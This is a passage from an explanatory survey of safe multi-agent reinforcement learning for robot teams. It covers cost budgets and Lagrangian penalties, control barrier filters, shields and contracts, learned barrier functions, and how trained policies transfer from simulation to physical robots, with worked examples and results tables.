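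### Learning inside a learned simulator

CA-MAMBA, which Shmueli and Shperberg presented in October 2026, aims to reduce the number of steps that training needs. The program trains a world model, a neural network that predicts what will happen next, and lets the agents practise inside it:

1. The agents complete an episode in the actual environment, and the program stores it.
2. The world model learns from stored episodes to predict each agent's next observations, reward and cost.
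3. Starting from stored situations, the model generates short imagined sequences, with rewards and costs for 14 steps.
4. The agents improve their policies on these sequences, using a Lagrangian penalty.
5. The program adjusts the multiplier according to the cost of the episode from the actual environment.

The actual environment in these experiments was itself a simulator. The researchers used three of the speed tasks with the same budget of 25, and trained most methods three times. Each table cell gives return, then cost.

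| Task | CA-MAMBA, 1 million steps | MAPPO-Lagrangian, 1 million | MAPPO-Lagrangian, 10 million | MACPO, 1 million | MACPO, 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x4 Ant | 1,836 / 17.4 | 439 / 0.1 | 1,580 / 1.4 | 268 / 0.2 | 798 / 10.5 |
| 4x2 Ant | 1,574 / 0.5 | 562 / 0.3 | 1,866 / 0.1 | 374 / 0.3 | 1,287 / 23.6 |
| 2x3 HalfCheetah | 2,527 / 16.6 | 791 / 0.2 | 1,141 / 0.0 | 207 / 0.0 | 1,374 / 22.0 |

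After 1 million steps, the older methods had very low costs because their robots had barely learned to move, while CA-MAMBA's robots were already running near the speed limit. With ten times as many steps, MAPPO-Lagrangian beat CA-MAMBA's result on one of the three tasks.

Needing fewer training steps helps most when each step is slow or risky, as on physical robots. In a fast simulator, a method that needs fewer steps may not finish training sooner. One million steps of 2x3 HalfCheetah took about 4.5 hours with CA-MAMBA and 0.7 hours with MAPPO-Lagrangian, so MAPPO-Lagrangian could complete more than 6 million steps in the time CA-MAMBA took to complete one million.

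CA-MAMBA trained in fewer steps than MACPO, but each step was not safer. On 2x4 Ant, its average cost reached 83 after 800,000 steps before falling back below 25. Over the first million steps, its episodes exceeded the budget by about 14,500 in total, while MACPO's excess was close to zero. Over complete training runs, however, CA-MAMBA incurred a lower total cost, about 23,000 in 1 million steps compared with about 93,000 in 10 million for MACPO.

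These returns cannot be compared directly with Patel and Truong's. Both pairs ran MAPPO-Lagrangian on 2x3 HalfCheetah with the same library and cost budget, but Patel and Truong report a return of 1,882 after 3 million steps, while Shmueli and Shperberg report 1,141 after 10 million. Part of the difference may be due to measurement, because Patel and Truong measured return in separate tests without random exploration, and Shmueli and Shperberg measured it in episodes during training.

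### Setting the price of a violation

Shmueli and Shperberg also tested how the multiplier affects the result. They scaled reward and cost so that a multiplier of 1 weights the two equally. The table lists return, then cost, for 2x3 HalfCheetah after 1 million steps under two budgets. They trained the version with a fixed multiplier of 1 in two sets of three runs, so each cell for that version has two results.

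| How the program sets the multiplier | Budget 5 | Budget 25 |
|---|---|---|
| From measured cost | 1,974 / 18.2 | 2,527 / 16.6 |
| From measured cost, in steps ten times as large | 1,481 / 4.6 | 1,149 / 0.0 |
| From the cost that the world model predicts | 1,971 / 29.1 | 1,913 / 87.0 |
| Fixed at 1 | 1,954 / 0.6; 1,985 / 2.4 | 2,282 / 2.7; 1,905 / 1.2 |
| Fixed at 0 | 2,683 / 474 | 2,550 / 400 |

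Under the strict budget, the standard multiplier rose too slowly, and the cost ended at more than three times the limit. Updating the multiplier in larger steps solved that problem but cut the return by more than half under the looser budget, where the standard multiplier was already good enough. A fixed multiplier of 1 met both budgets, but a researcher could not have known in advance that 1 would work.

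A team can fail at its task if the penalty for cost is too high. In a StarCraft battle between two groups of eight soldiers, the cost was the number of soldiers lost. With a penalty multiplier of 1, the agents won 97% of battles at an average cost of 1.75. With a multiplier of 5, they avoided fighting and won none. Their cost was still the maximum of 8, because surviving soldiers are also added to the cost when time runs out.

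The world model underestimated the cost in 17 of the 18 runs in which the researchers measured it, by about a third in two typical settings. A multiplier based on its predictions penalized cost too little, and under the budget of 25 only one run in three finished within the limit. Individual runs varied widely, but underestimating the cost would be expected to lead to exceeding the budget. This matters for simulated safety tests more widely, because a team can stay within its budget in a simulator that underestimates danger and exceed it elsewhere. Taking the cost from actual episodes corrected the multiplier, although the policies still learned which actions to avoid from the model's imperfect predictions.

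CA-MAMBA's agents also exchange information while they act. When the researchers stopped this exchange during data collection, the return stayed about the same on 4x2 Ant but fell from 2,527 to 982 on 2x3 HalfCheetah, where the average cost rose to 64. A team that depends on messages may therefore need a reliable network both to perform well and to stay within its budget.

### Separate robots in the same arena

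In all these speed tasks the agents share one body. Patel and Truong's comparison also includes the three levels of MultiGoal, in which two separate ants walk to goals of their own colours. Their full results table shows that at level 0 every method has a cost of exactly zero and meets the budget from the first test onwards. This contradicts their statement that in all MultiGoal settings "no method reaches the cost budget within the training horizon".

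Safety-Gymnasium lists no costs at level 0, so no behaviour could exceed the budget there. The statement is correct only for levels 1 and 2, where a team can incur costs.

The error matters because the summary of results includes a "feasible return" for MultiGoal, meaning the best return within the budget, and all the MultiGoal figures come from level 0. Co2PO's return of 10 against MAPPO-Lagrangian's 7.09 therefore shows that Co2PO's ants were better at reaching goals when nothing was forbidden. HAPPO, which ignores cost, scored higher than both, at 13.

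An appendix also counts how many of the seven tasks Co2PO finished within budget when agents predicted danger over different numbers of steps. The three-step version matches the averages in the main results, but the list of settings gives eight steps. The appendix counts four tasks within budget for the three-step version, while the full table shows five: the four speed tasks and level 0. Neither count shows that Co2PO stayed within budget on a MultiGoal task with costs.

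The table gives the average return and cost at the end of training on the two levels that have costs. The cost budget is 25.

| Method | Level 1: return | Level 1: cost | Level 2: return | Level 2: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO | 1.66 | 78.2 | 1.60 | 83.5 |
| HAPPO | 8.84 | 47.4 | 3.72 | 86.6 |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 1.93 | 56.3 | 1.17 | 76.3 |
| MACPO | −0.12 | 76.5 | −0.07 | 59.4 |
| Co2PO | 2.59 | 78.8 | 1.11 | 71.3 |

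Every method ended training with a cost about two to three and a half times the budget, and none met the budget at any test during training. The constrained algorithms were not reliably safer than the others. At level 1, HAPPO had the lowest cost and by far the highest return. At level 2, MACPO had the lowest cost, but its ants made no progress towards their goals.

One likely reason is that untrained robots started within the budget in the speed tasks but over it in MultiGoal. A robot that has not yet learned to run is automatically under a speed limit, so MAPPO-Lagrangian met the budget in the speed tasks at the first test, after 16,000 steps. In MultiGoal, the ants had to learn to walk, find a goal and avoid the hazards, all within 3 million steps. MACPO's theorem also does not cover a team that starts outside its limits.

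Patel and Truong's comparison shows that success with several agents in one body is weak evidence that a method will work for robots that share a floor. It doesn't show that budgets cannot work for separate robots. In Liu and Li's warehouse grid, described earlier, a constrained algorithm reduced unsafe events to zero, although it took 50 million steps and the robots only had to choose between a few simple moves. Meeting the MultiGoal budget would have shown only that a team could avoid hazards and vases, because the listed costs do not include collisions between the two ants.

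## Blocking unsafe actions while the robots run

A team can meet its cost budget, which limits average cost, and still crash in some episodes. The two ants in MultiGoal exceeded their budget. A safety filter checks each action the policy proposes and replaces any that isn't permitted before it reaches the motors. If engineers know enough about how the robots move, they can use a filter to try to enforce the strict rule h(sₜ) ≤ 0 at every step.

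### A limit on how fast danger may grow

Many filters for robots use a control barrier function, which limits how fast the system may approach an unsafe state. In its simplest form this is the constraint function h itself, and the filter permits only actions that satisfy

dh/dt ≤ −αh,

where α is a positive constant. While the robots are safe, h is negative and −αh is positive, so h may rise. The permitted rate shrinks as h approaches 0 and reaches zero at the limit. If the robots start safe and always satisfy the condition, h(t) never exceeds h(0)e^(−αt), which stays below 0.

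Suppose two robots are 0.5 metres apart and have to stay at least 0.2 metres apart. With D as their distance, h = 0.2 − D = −0.3, and h rises at exactly the speed at which the gap closes. If α is 1 per second, the closing speed may be at most 0.3 metres per second. Each robot's policy proposes to drive at 0.25 metres per second towards the other, which would close the gap at 0.5. The filter then finds the nearest permitted pair of speeds by solving a small optimization problem:

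minimize (v_A − 0.25)² + (v_B − 0.25)²

subject to v_A + v_B ≤ 0.3.

The solution slows both robots to 0.15 metres per second. The filter repeats the calculation as they approach, so the distance between them after t seconds is 0.2 + 0.3e^(−t) metres. The distance is 0.31 metres after one second and 0.24 metres after two, and it never falls to 0.2 metres.

The constant α determines how early the filter acts. With α = 1, it starts to slow these robots when they are 0.7 metres apart. With α = 5, it starts at 0.3 metres, and with α = 0.1, it starts at 5.2 metres, which would make a busy warehouse very slow. According to *Safe, Remote-Access Swarm Robotics Research on the Robotarium* (2016), the Robotarium's filter runs alongside each user's controller and changes the commands as little as safety allows.

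Each robot can run the filter on its own computer if both solve the same problem and each carries out its part of the solution. *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety* (Choi, Aloor and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this cooperative case from one in which the other party may do anything. If robot B has no filter and keeps driving at 0.25 metres per second, the gap closes at 0.4 metres per second, so robot A's share of the slowing is not enough. A filter that assumes the worst about B would limit A to 0.05 metres per second and make it reverse once the gap fell below 0.45 metres.

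### When the model of the robot is wrong

The calculation assumes that a robot can change its speed instantly. If each robot can slow by at most 0.2 metres per second every second, the two need 0.31 metres to stop from a closing speed of 0.5 metres per second, but they have only 0.3 metres to spare. They can no longer avoid breaking the rule, even though h is still well below 0.

A valid barrier function for such robots has to include speed. Zhang, So and colleagues (2024), in *GCBF+*, tested one from earlier work, which in the sign used here is

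h = w − √(4a(D − D_min)),

where w is the closing speed, a is the greatest acceleration or braking of each robot, and D_min is the minimum distance. In the example h is 0.5 − 0.49 = 0.01, so this function correctly classifies the situation as unsafe. In simulation it kept almost all robots free of collisions, but fewer of them reached their goals, because a robot braked as hard as it could whenever the optimization problem had no solution. The researchers suspect that the few remaining collisions came from the simulator's time steps, since the safety proof assumes that the filter acts continuously.

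For more complicated vehicles, a computer can work out the barrier function in advance. Choi and colleagues calculate V, the closest that two vehicles will come to each other from a given starting situation if both do their best to stay apart. With the sign convention used here, their barrier function is the required distance minus V. For a pair of air taxis, the calculation took less than an hour on one graphics processor.

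Some modelling errors matter more than others. If the two robots drive 20% faster than commanded, the gap closes at 1.2(D − 0.2) metres per second, and that speed still falls to zero when they are 0.2 metres apart. But if their sensors overestimate the distance by 5 centimetres, they can get as close as 0.15 metres without the filter detecting a violation.

### Rules that conflict when a third robot arrives

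A filter for a team has one condition for each pair of robots, and sometimes no action satisfies them all. Suppose robot A has broken down in an aisle. Robot B drives towards it at 0.5 metres per second, and robot C follows B at 1 metre per second. B and C can each slow down by up to 0.5 metres per second every second. B is 0.3 metres further from A than the minimum distance, and C is 0.6 metres further from B than the minimum.

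B needs 0.25 metres to stop, so it can avoid A. C can avoid B as long as B keeps moving, because C needs only 0.25 metres of the gap to slow to B's speed. Each pair is safe when considered alone. But B has to stop, which means C must stop too, and C needs 1 metre to do so. Even if B uses all 0.3 metres it has for stopping, C has only 0.9 metres. The robots will break one of the two rules whatever they do.

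Researchers use the term "leaky corner" for a situation in which each pair of robots could avoid a collision on its own, but the whole team cannot avoid every collision at once. Choi and colleagues show one with three simulated aircraft. Each pair starts in a state from which it could avoid a near-collision, but the aircraft still come too close even though all of them try to avoid it. Computing the safe states for the whole team would identify these situations, but the calculation quickly becomes too large as robots are added.

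*Safety Barrier Certificates for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems* (2016) noted that crowding can make the filter's optimization problem unsolvable. A common workaround is to add slack, which lets the filter violate a condition slightly, at a large penalty, so that it can always return an action. Rostomyan, Savla and Ioannou (2026), in *A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution*, prove an upper limit on the slack their filter uses and enlarge the safety margin to compensate. Part of the slack comes from the robots' limited braking, and raising the penalty does not remove that part.

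### Teaching the team to stay out of trouble

Choi and colleagues use learning to keep robots away from situations that the filter cannot resolve. Their method, layered safety, has four parts:

1. They calculate a conflict range, the distance beyond which a robot can keep clear of another whatever the other does. For small drones that must stay 0.5 metres apart, it is 1 metre.
2. They train the policy with a penalty that applies only when at least two other robots are within this range. The penalty grows as those robots come closer and as they approach faster.
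3. At each step, the filter handles only the neighbour that poses the most urgent danger.
4. Training starts without the filter. Halfway through, the program switches it on and gradually raises the required distance from zero to its full value, so that the robots learn to do the task before they have to do it safely.

The penalty is based on a proof that a robot can cooperate with a neighbour inside the conflict range while the others keep clear of both, as long as every pair that includes the robot is still safe and no other neighbour is inside that range. However, the proof is from one robot's point of view, and its neighbours' evasive moves may still interfere with each other, so the method guarantees safety only for pairs.

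The researchers tested it on simulated air taxis around San Francisco, which must fly at 60 knots or more, so they cannot stop to avoid a conflict. In one scenario, eight aircraft merged into a single route, and in the other, 16 flew along two crossing routes. The table gives averages over 25 episodes. "Too close" is the share of recorded moments at which aircraft were closer together than the minimum distance.

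| Training | Merging: travel time | Too close | Crossing: travel time | Too close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 676 s | 0.055% | 987 s | 0.058% |
| Filter, no penalty | 618 s | 0.042% | 781 s | 0.129% |
| Filter and penalty | 451 s | 0.021% | 661 s | 0.056% |

Layered safety cut travel time by a third in both scenarios compared with training without either part. It also reduced violations by more than half in the merging scenario but barely changed them at the crossing. Training with the filter alone more than doubled violations at the crossing, possibly because faster aircraft met more often in the middle. No version eliminated violations, which is consistent with a guarantee that covers only pairs of aircraft.

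### Deadlock in the corridor

A filter can also keep robots safe by preventing them from doing anything useful. In the two-robot example, the permitted closing speed falls towards zero as the gap approaches 0.2 metres. If this happens in the narrow corridor, both robots almost stop, facing each other.

Neither robot backs away because the filter minimizes the sum of squared changes to their current commands. At the limit, the two speeds may add up to at most zero. Stopping both robots changes each command by 0.25, which gives a sum of 0.125. Letting A continue while B reverses at the same speed changes only B's command, but by 0.5, which gives 0.25. The filter therefore stops both, without taking into account whether either robot will ever reach its goal.

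*Deadlock Analysis and Resolution in Multi-Robot Systems (Extended Version)* (2019) defines deadlock as a state in which robots stop before reaching their goals and stay there unless something intervenes. A small push may free them, but they can deadlock again.

One remedy is to treat the robots unequally. If changes to A's command count four times as much as changes to B's, the nearest permitted solution at the limit is for A to drive forward at 0.15 metres per second while B reverses at the same speed. But B would then reverse all the way to its starting point unless its policy turned into the recess. Rostomyan and colleagues express such preferences in a yielding matrix, which describes how the robots influence each other. They prove that deadlock cannot occur if this matrix and the robots' ordinary controller meet certain conditions. In simulation, their robots coordinated under different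 preferences and coped with robot failures.

### Computing a shield from a model and a rule

A shield is a filter built from a finite model and a logical rule. Researchers had used shields for single learners before ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, extended them to teams. Their program computes a shield before training begins:

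1. The designer provides a rough model of the environment with a finite number of states. It needs only the details that matter for the rule, such as the distance between two robots.
2. The program translates the rule, for example "the robots are never in the same cell", into a small machine that reads events one at a time and enters a bad state when the rule is broken.
3. It combines the model and the machine into a game. In each round the environment produces an observation, and the shield answers with an action for every robot.
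4. It removes every state in which the rule is already broken, then every state from which the environment could force the game into a removed state. It repeats this until nothing more needs removing.
5. While the robots run, the shield lets a joint action through if it leads to a remaining state. Otherwise, it substitutes a safe joint action that changes as few robots' actions as possible.

In the researchers' example, two robots on a row of cells can each move left, move right or stay. When they stand next to each other, the shield blocks three of the nine joint actions: the one in which both move towards each other, and the two in which one stays and the other moves into it. If the left robot stays and the right one tries to move left, the shield makes both stay. It also gives the right robot a penalty of 1, so that the learning algorithm can learn to avoid that move.

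Unlike a simple barrier function, a shield can enforce rules about the order of events, such as the earlier rule for the recess, because it keeps track of what has happened. It also blocks actions that are harmless now but would make a later violation unavoidable. These guarantees hold only if the model includes everything the real robots can do. For example, a shield computed for robots that always stop within one cell gives no protection when a wheel slips and a robot travels farther.

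The main obstacle is the size of the game. On a floor with 100 cells, two robots have 10,000 possible arrangements, three have a million and four have 100 million. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues therefore also tested factored shields, each of which covers one part of the joint state space and monitors only the robots currently in that part. Robots join and leave shields as they move. In six test problems, both the single shield and the factored shields kept the agents safe throughout training without making the learned policies worse, and the factored shields scaled better to larger teams.

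### Shields that rely on promises

A single shield also needs a central computer that receives every robot's proposed action before any robot moves. If each robot instead has its own shield, with no information about the other robots' choices, that shield can permit only actions that are safe whatever the others do. At the bottleneck described earlier, the only unsafe joint action is for both robots to go. Neither shield can let its robot go, because the other might go too, so both robots wait forever.

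Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, solve this problem with contracts. A contract assigns each agent an obligation, such as "robot B never goes first". Robot A's shield can then permit A to go. An earlier method, described in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024), required a fixed order in which each agent relied only on the agents before it. Contracts let agents rely on each other, because the program checks all the obligations together:

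1. The program lists possible contracts and keeps those whose obligations together imply the team's safety rule.
2. For each one, it looks for the largest set of states in which every agent can have a list of permitted actions such that any combination of choices from these lists keeps the team inside the set.
3. If the starting state belongs to the set, the program certifies the contract and gives each agent its own list for each state.
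4. During training, a selector tries the certified contracts for several episodes each. It favours those with high recent team returns, while giving rarely tried contracts another chance. It changes contracts only between episodes.

Adalat and colleagues prove that the team keeps its rule under any certified contract, provided the finite model is accurate in the respects that matter and each agent can work out its own list from what it observes. The best safe behaviour is available only if some certified contract allows it, and the selector is not guaranteed to settle on that contract.

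The researchers compared 15 algorithms, with and without shields, in six environments. They trained each one three times for a million steps.

| Environment | Learning agents | Safety rule | Contracts checked | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car Platoon | 2 | Keep the gap to the car ahead within limits | 12,001 | 22 |
| Connector | 2 | Keep each agent's reserved route clear | 4,097 | 81 |
| Flatland | 2 | No train gets stuck in a deadlock | 4,097 | 337 |
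| Level-Based Foraging | 2 | No agent tries to load food that is too heavy for those present | 4,097 | 390 |
| Pressure Plate | 3 | The runner always has a way back through the doors until the goal is reached | 2 | 1 |
| RWARE | 2 | An empty robot does not keep blocking one that carries a requested shelf | 1,369 | 16 |

The benefit of a contract is clearest in Pressure Plate, where two agents hold doors open by standing on plates while a third runs to the goal. With independent shields, the runner has to stay away from the doors because a holder might leave its plate at any moment. Once a contract obliges both holders to stay on their plates, the runner's shield can let it through.

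In Connector and RWARE, no set of independent shields could enforce the chosen rule. Where independent shields were possible, agents with contracts earned more reward than agents without them, and their results approached those of a centrally controlled team with a single shield. Choosing between contracts added little to the training time, not counting the time needed to build the list of contracts.

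These experiments provide little evidence about traffic between many robots. No environment had more than three learning agents, and the program still uses a model of the whole team's state, which grows with each added robot. Only the Car Platoon rule covers collisions between vehicles. The RWARE rule covers giving way in a queue, and the RWARE simulator itself resolves collisions.

### Learning the barrier function

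Calculating a barrier function or a shield in advance requires a usable model and a manageable number of robots. In GCBF+, Zhang and colleagues instead train a neural network as the barrier function. For each robot, the network takes in the relative positions of nearby robots, their speeds where these matter, and laser readings of obstacles. A neighbour's influence falls to zero at the edge of the sensing range, so the function's value does not jump when a robot enters that range.

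The training program repeats three steps:

1. It runs the current policy and labels the situations that occur. A collision counts as unsafe, and a situation followed by a long enough stretch without collisions, usually 32 time steps, counts as safe. The rest stay unlabelled.
2. It adjusts the network so that its output has the right sign in labelled situations and satisfies the barrier condition.
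3. It solves the filter's optimization problem for the whole team at once, starting from a simple controller that heads for the goal, and trains each robot's policy to imitate the result.

GCBF+ uses a filter to train the policy. After training, only the policy runs on the robots, so no component checks its actions at run time.

Under the theorem behind GCBF+, a team of any size that starts safe stays safe if the function satisfies the barrier condition for every robot in every situation and never classifies a collision as safe. The theorem does not show that the trained network meets these conditions, and Zhang and colleagues consider this difficult, if not impossible, to verify.

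The researchers trained GCBF+ with eight robots and eight obstacles, which took about three hours, and tested it with up to 1,024 robots. With about one robot per square unit of floor and 128 obstacles, more than 98% of the robots reached their goals without a collision. When the researchers packed more robots into an area of fixed size, the safety rate for the largest team was a little over 80% in the hardest cases. At 80%, about 200 of 1,024 robots would be involved in collisions that a perfect barrier function would have prevented.

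GCBF+ still did better than the alternatives in these crowds. Hand-designed filters with α = 0.1 were about as safe but left many robots short of their goals, and with α = 1 they required more than the motors could deliver. GCBF+ robots also reached their goals less often as crowding increased, probably because the simple controller that the policy imitates cannot resolve deadlocks. Six real drones swapped places in 32 trials without any collisions, but the crowd in which the simulated robots failed was far larger.

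### Learning without a model

GCBF+ still needs the robots' equations of motion and a controller that can find the goal. DGPPO, which Zhang, So and colleagues (2025), in *Discrete GCBF Proximal Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Safe Optimal Control*, introduced, needs neither. It relies on a simple fact about any fixed policy. Let V(s) be the highest value that h will reach from state s onwards if the robots follow the policy. One step later, the highest value still to come can only be the same or lower, so V never rises. While V is at most 0, it therefore satisfies the barrier condition for discrete steps:

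V(next) ≤ (1 − a)V(now), with a between 0 and 1.

Setting a outside its limits can allow unsafe actions. If V is −0.3 and a is 0.3, V may rise to −0.21 in one step, but with a = 1.2 it could rise to +0.06, which is unsafe. When the researchers trained a team with a = 1.2, its policy was unsafe, while values between 0 and 1 worked about equally well.

The program learns V from episodes in which the robots follow the policy without random exploration. It improves the policy using a second set of episodes that includes exploration. Training rewards progress on the task only if the action satisfies the condition; otherwise, it discourages the violation. Under the Lagrangian method, by contrast, a large reward can outweigh a violation.

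In seven simulated tasks with three agents, DGPPO kept the share of safe agents close to 100% using the same settings for every task, and completed the tasks better than the other equally safe methods. MAPPO-Lagrangian and fixed penalties tended to achieve either safety or good performance, depending on their settings. DGPPO also did well with five and seven agents in the one task tested with larger teams. Replacing the learned V with h made the agents less safe, as expected when a robot's momentum matters.

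Zhang and colleagues' safety proof is again conditional. The team is safe if the condition holds in every state, which the researchers acknowledge is hard to achieve through learning. The proof also leaves out random disturbances. In *Safe and Scalable Multi-Drone Payload Transport via CBF-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Choi, So and colleagues later used DGPPO for drones that carry a shared load.

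The layered safety paper compares its method with DGPPO to test how well DGPPO's learned safety extends to a larger group. Both methods were trained with four simulated drones, and neither had trouble with four in the test. When eight drones had to fly between two lines in random order, every drone reached its goal under both methods. The DGPPO drones were too close to each other at 9.1% of recorded moments, while those with layered safety never were. A hand-designed barrier filter did about as badly as DGPPO, at 8.8%. Layered safety had the advantage of an exact model of the drones and a filter that stayed on during the test, so the comparison does not show that its policy had learned more about safety.

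### What a collision count measures with a filter on

A collision count with a filter running measures the policy and the filter together, as with Müller's action mask. Choi and colleagues trained drone policies in nine ways, some with the filter and some without, and then tested all of them in simulation with the filter on. The only drones that broke the minimum distance were those the simulator had placed too close together at the start. The collision figures therefore could not be used to rank the policies, but other measures could. The table shows four of the nine policies in a test with six drones, each with three waypoints to pass.

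| Training | Several drones within conflict range | Waypoints reached, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 21.9% | 2.11 |
| Filter, no penalty | 16.9% | 2.33 |
| Filter and conflict penalty | 15.1% | 2.42 |
| Most cautious of the nine | 6.9% | 1.74 |

The policy trained without regard for safety got into crowded situations most often and relied on the filter to get out of them. The most cautious policy did this least often, but it also completed the least of its task.

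Besides running the same episodes with the filter off, a tester can log how often the filter acts and how much it changes the robots' commands. In the two-robot example, the tester would see that the filter cut each robot's speed by 0.1 metres per second, whereas robots that had learned to slow down would need no correction. Collision counts would not distinguish the two cases, because both would be zero. Zero collisions on the Robotarium, where the physical robots also run behind a filter, therefore do not by themselves show that the robots have learned to avoid each other.

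These measures matter because a policy that needs constant correction will perform badly once engineers add a filter at deployment. Choi and colleagues flew three real drones through two shared waypoints and on to separate landing places. The drones finished in 12.95 seconds with the policy trained by layered safety, and in 25.29 seconds with a policy trained without the filter. In the slower flight, the filter kept one drone away from the others, so it missed its first waypoint and had to go round again.

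## What happens when trained teams are moved to physical robots

Researchers measure the sim-to-real gap by running the same trained policies in a simulator and on physical robots and comparing the scores. Transfer is called zero-shot when the policies get no further training before they run on the robots. Such comparisons are rare for robot teams. Abdalwhab and colleagues note that very little research on multi-robot navigation has included tests on real robots, and that most of those tests took place in laboratories.

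### 160 runs on the Robotarium

Jain and colleagues trained policies with four algorithms (PQN, QMIX, MAPPO and IPPO) on each of the eight Robotarium scenarios described earlier. For each algorithm and scenario, they ran the best of five trained policies five times on the physical robots and compared the results with simulated runs. This made 160 hardware runs, each with three or four robots.

Neither the hardware runs nor the matching simulated runs had a collision. Because the safety filter was on in both settings, this shows that the filter kept working on real robots despite the change of solver, but it is not evidence about the policies.

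Only the task results show how well the policies themselves transferred. In several scenarios, these results changed little. In Discovery, robots trained with IPPO tagged an average of 5.6 landmarks both in simulation and on hardware, and in Arctic Transport the teams succeeded in every simulated run and in 19 of 20 hardware runs. The differences were largest in Predator-Prey and Continuous-RWARE.

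| Scenario and measure | Setting | PQN | QMIX | MAPPO | IPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predator-Prey, tags per run | Simulator | 4.4 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 5.2 |
| | Robots | 1.4 | 3.6 | 0.6 | 3.8 |
| Continuous-RWARE, shelves delivered per run | Simulator | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| | Robots | 0.8 | 6.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

In Predator-Prey, PQN's robots made about two-thirds fewer tags on hardware than in the simulator, while QMIX's made nine times as many. QMIX ranked last in the simulator but came a close second to IPPO on the robots.

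Averages over five runs are uncertain, and the Continuous-RWARE comparison is especially weak. Jain and colleagues also ran a larger simulated test, with 100 episodes for each of the five trained policies. In Continuous-RWARE, QMIX averaged 3.6 deliveries in this test and PQN averaged 5.9, far more than in the paired trial. Much of QMIX's apparent improvement on hardware may therefore come from an unlucky set of simulated runs. In Predator-Prey, however, QMIX did badly in the larger test too, averaging 0.6 tags per episode.

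### How a small position error grows

After looking at individual runs, Jain and colleagues concluded that in both scenarios, a small difference at certain moments changes the rest of the run. For example, the prey flees from the nearest robot. Suppose it has its back to the edge of the arena and a robot drives straight at it. The prey runs right if the robot is 1 centimetre to its left, and left if the robot is 1 centimetre to its right. Once the prey has run half a metre, a 2-centimetre difference in the robot's position has become a 1-metre difference in the prey's.

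Something similar can happen in Continuous-RWARE. A robot picks up a shelf by entering its zone. If it stops just short, it remains empty and can still drive underneath other shelves, so its teammates meet it in different places. After each delivery, the environment also randomly selects a new shelf for the robots to fetch. The four older scenarios are less sensitive because their robots mostly interact with stationary surroundings.

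Jain and colleagues conclude that a simulator can be accurate for single robots without being accurate for a team. This affects safety because the same amplification can change how often robots meet. In the narrow corridor, a few centimetres may determine which of two robots reaches the recess first, and so which one should give way. If each robot's estimate of the other's position is slightly wrong, both may try to go. With the filter on, the Robotarium trial could not show whether such differences change the collision rate.

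### Training with noisy actions

As a simple remedy, Jain and colleagues added random noise to the robots' actions during training in Predator-Prey. This is a form of domain randomisation, in which the simulator varies its conditions so that the policy learns to tolerate differences. The noise pushes the robots slightly off course, so the policy is trained on positions they would otherwise rarely reach. The table shows the average number of tags over 15 runs, five from each of three starting arrangements.

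| Algorithm | Training | Simulator | Robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| PQN | Without noise | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| PQN | With noise | 6.7 | 4.7 |
| QMIX | Without noise | 0.3 | 2.6 |
| QMIX | With noise | 1.7 | 1.8 |

Training with noise clearly helped PQN, whose robots then made almost three times as many tags on hardware. The gap between simulation and hardware shrank from 47% of the simulated score to 30%, although in absolute terms it grew from 1.4 tags to 2.0.

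With QMIX, the gap almost disappeared, but the robots' tags fell from 2.6 to 1.8. That drop is within the margin of error, so noise may not have made them worse. Still, a small gap means only that the simulator predicts the hardware result well, and that result may be poor. The same applies to safety, since a team could collide as often in simulation as on hardware. This experiment also had no collisions, again with the filter on.

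### What a count of zero can show

A trial without collisions still leaves room for a collision rate above zero. Suppose each run has the same probability p of a collision and the runs are independent, so that the outcome of one has no bearing on the others. The probability of seeing no collisions in n runs is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

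(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For large n this is close to 3/n.

| Runs without a collision | Upper bound per run | Where this number of runs occurs |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | One algorithm in one Robotarium scenario |
| 20 | 14% | All four algorithms in one scenario |
| 32 | 9% | The earlier flights in which six GCBF+ drones swapped places |
| 160 | 1.9% | The whole Robotarium comparison |

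The bound of 1.9% applies to the average over that mix of tasks and algorithms. If seven scenarios were perfectly safe and the eighth had a collision in 14% of runs, the experiment would have had about a 5% chance of recording no collisions. A company that used its robots only for the eighth task would face the 14% rate.

The independence assumption is also doubtful, because the robots ran in one laboratory with the same filter, and each policy ran five times. If collisions happen only when, say, a tracking camera is misaligned, 20 runs on a day when it is aligned provide little more evidence than one. In that case, the true uncertainty is larger than the formula gives.

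Even the best bound in the table is loose for a working building. At 1.9% per run, a team that did the equivalent of 50 runs a day would have at least one collision on about 61% of days. To lower the bound to 0.1% per run, researchers would need almost 3,000 runs without a collision.

In *Physics-Informed Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Distributed Multi-Robot Problems*, Sebastián, Duong and colleagues (2024) trained four simulated robots to drive to their goals without colliding. They then tested the policy on the Robotarium with up to 16 robots. To imitate a poor network, they gave each communication link a 10% chance of being removed, and each message a 10% chance of being distorted and a 10% chance of being delayed by up to a third of a second.

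The success rate was above 95% for every team size in the Robotarium's simulator and 100% on the physical robots. The researchers made ten simulated runs for each team size but only three physical ones, which is too few to show that the task was easier on hardware. With three runs and no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 63%. The trial is good evidence that the policy can work on real robots with an unreliable network, but it provides little evidence about how often the policy fails.

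### Faster commands in a mock factory

The September 2026 factory trial by Abdalwhab and colleagues shows the policy's behaviour more directly, because the researchers describe a speed limit on the robots but no filter against collisions. Two wheeled robots drove back and forth in a 6-by-6-metre arena between a drop-off area and two boxes that represented machines. Their arms were switched off, and a robot counted as having collected or delivered a part when it reached the right place.

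The researchers had trained the policy to send 20 commands per second and wanted to know whether it would work better at other rates. They tested it in two layouts. The second was harder because the drop-off area was in a corner, which forced the robots to pass close to each other.

| | Simulator | Physical robots |
|---|---|---|
| Commands per second, first layout | 10, 20, 40, 60 and 120 | 20, 40, 60 and 120 |
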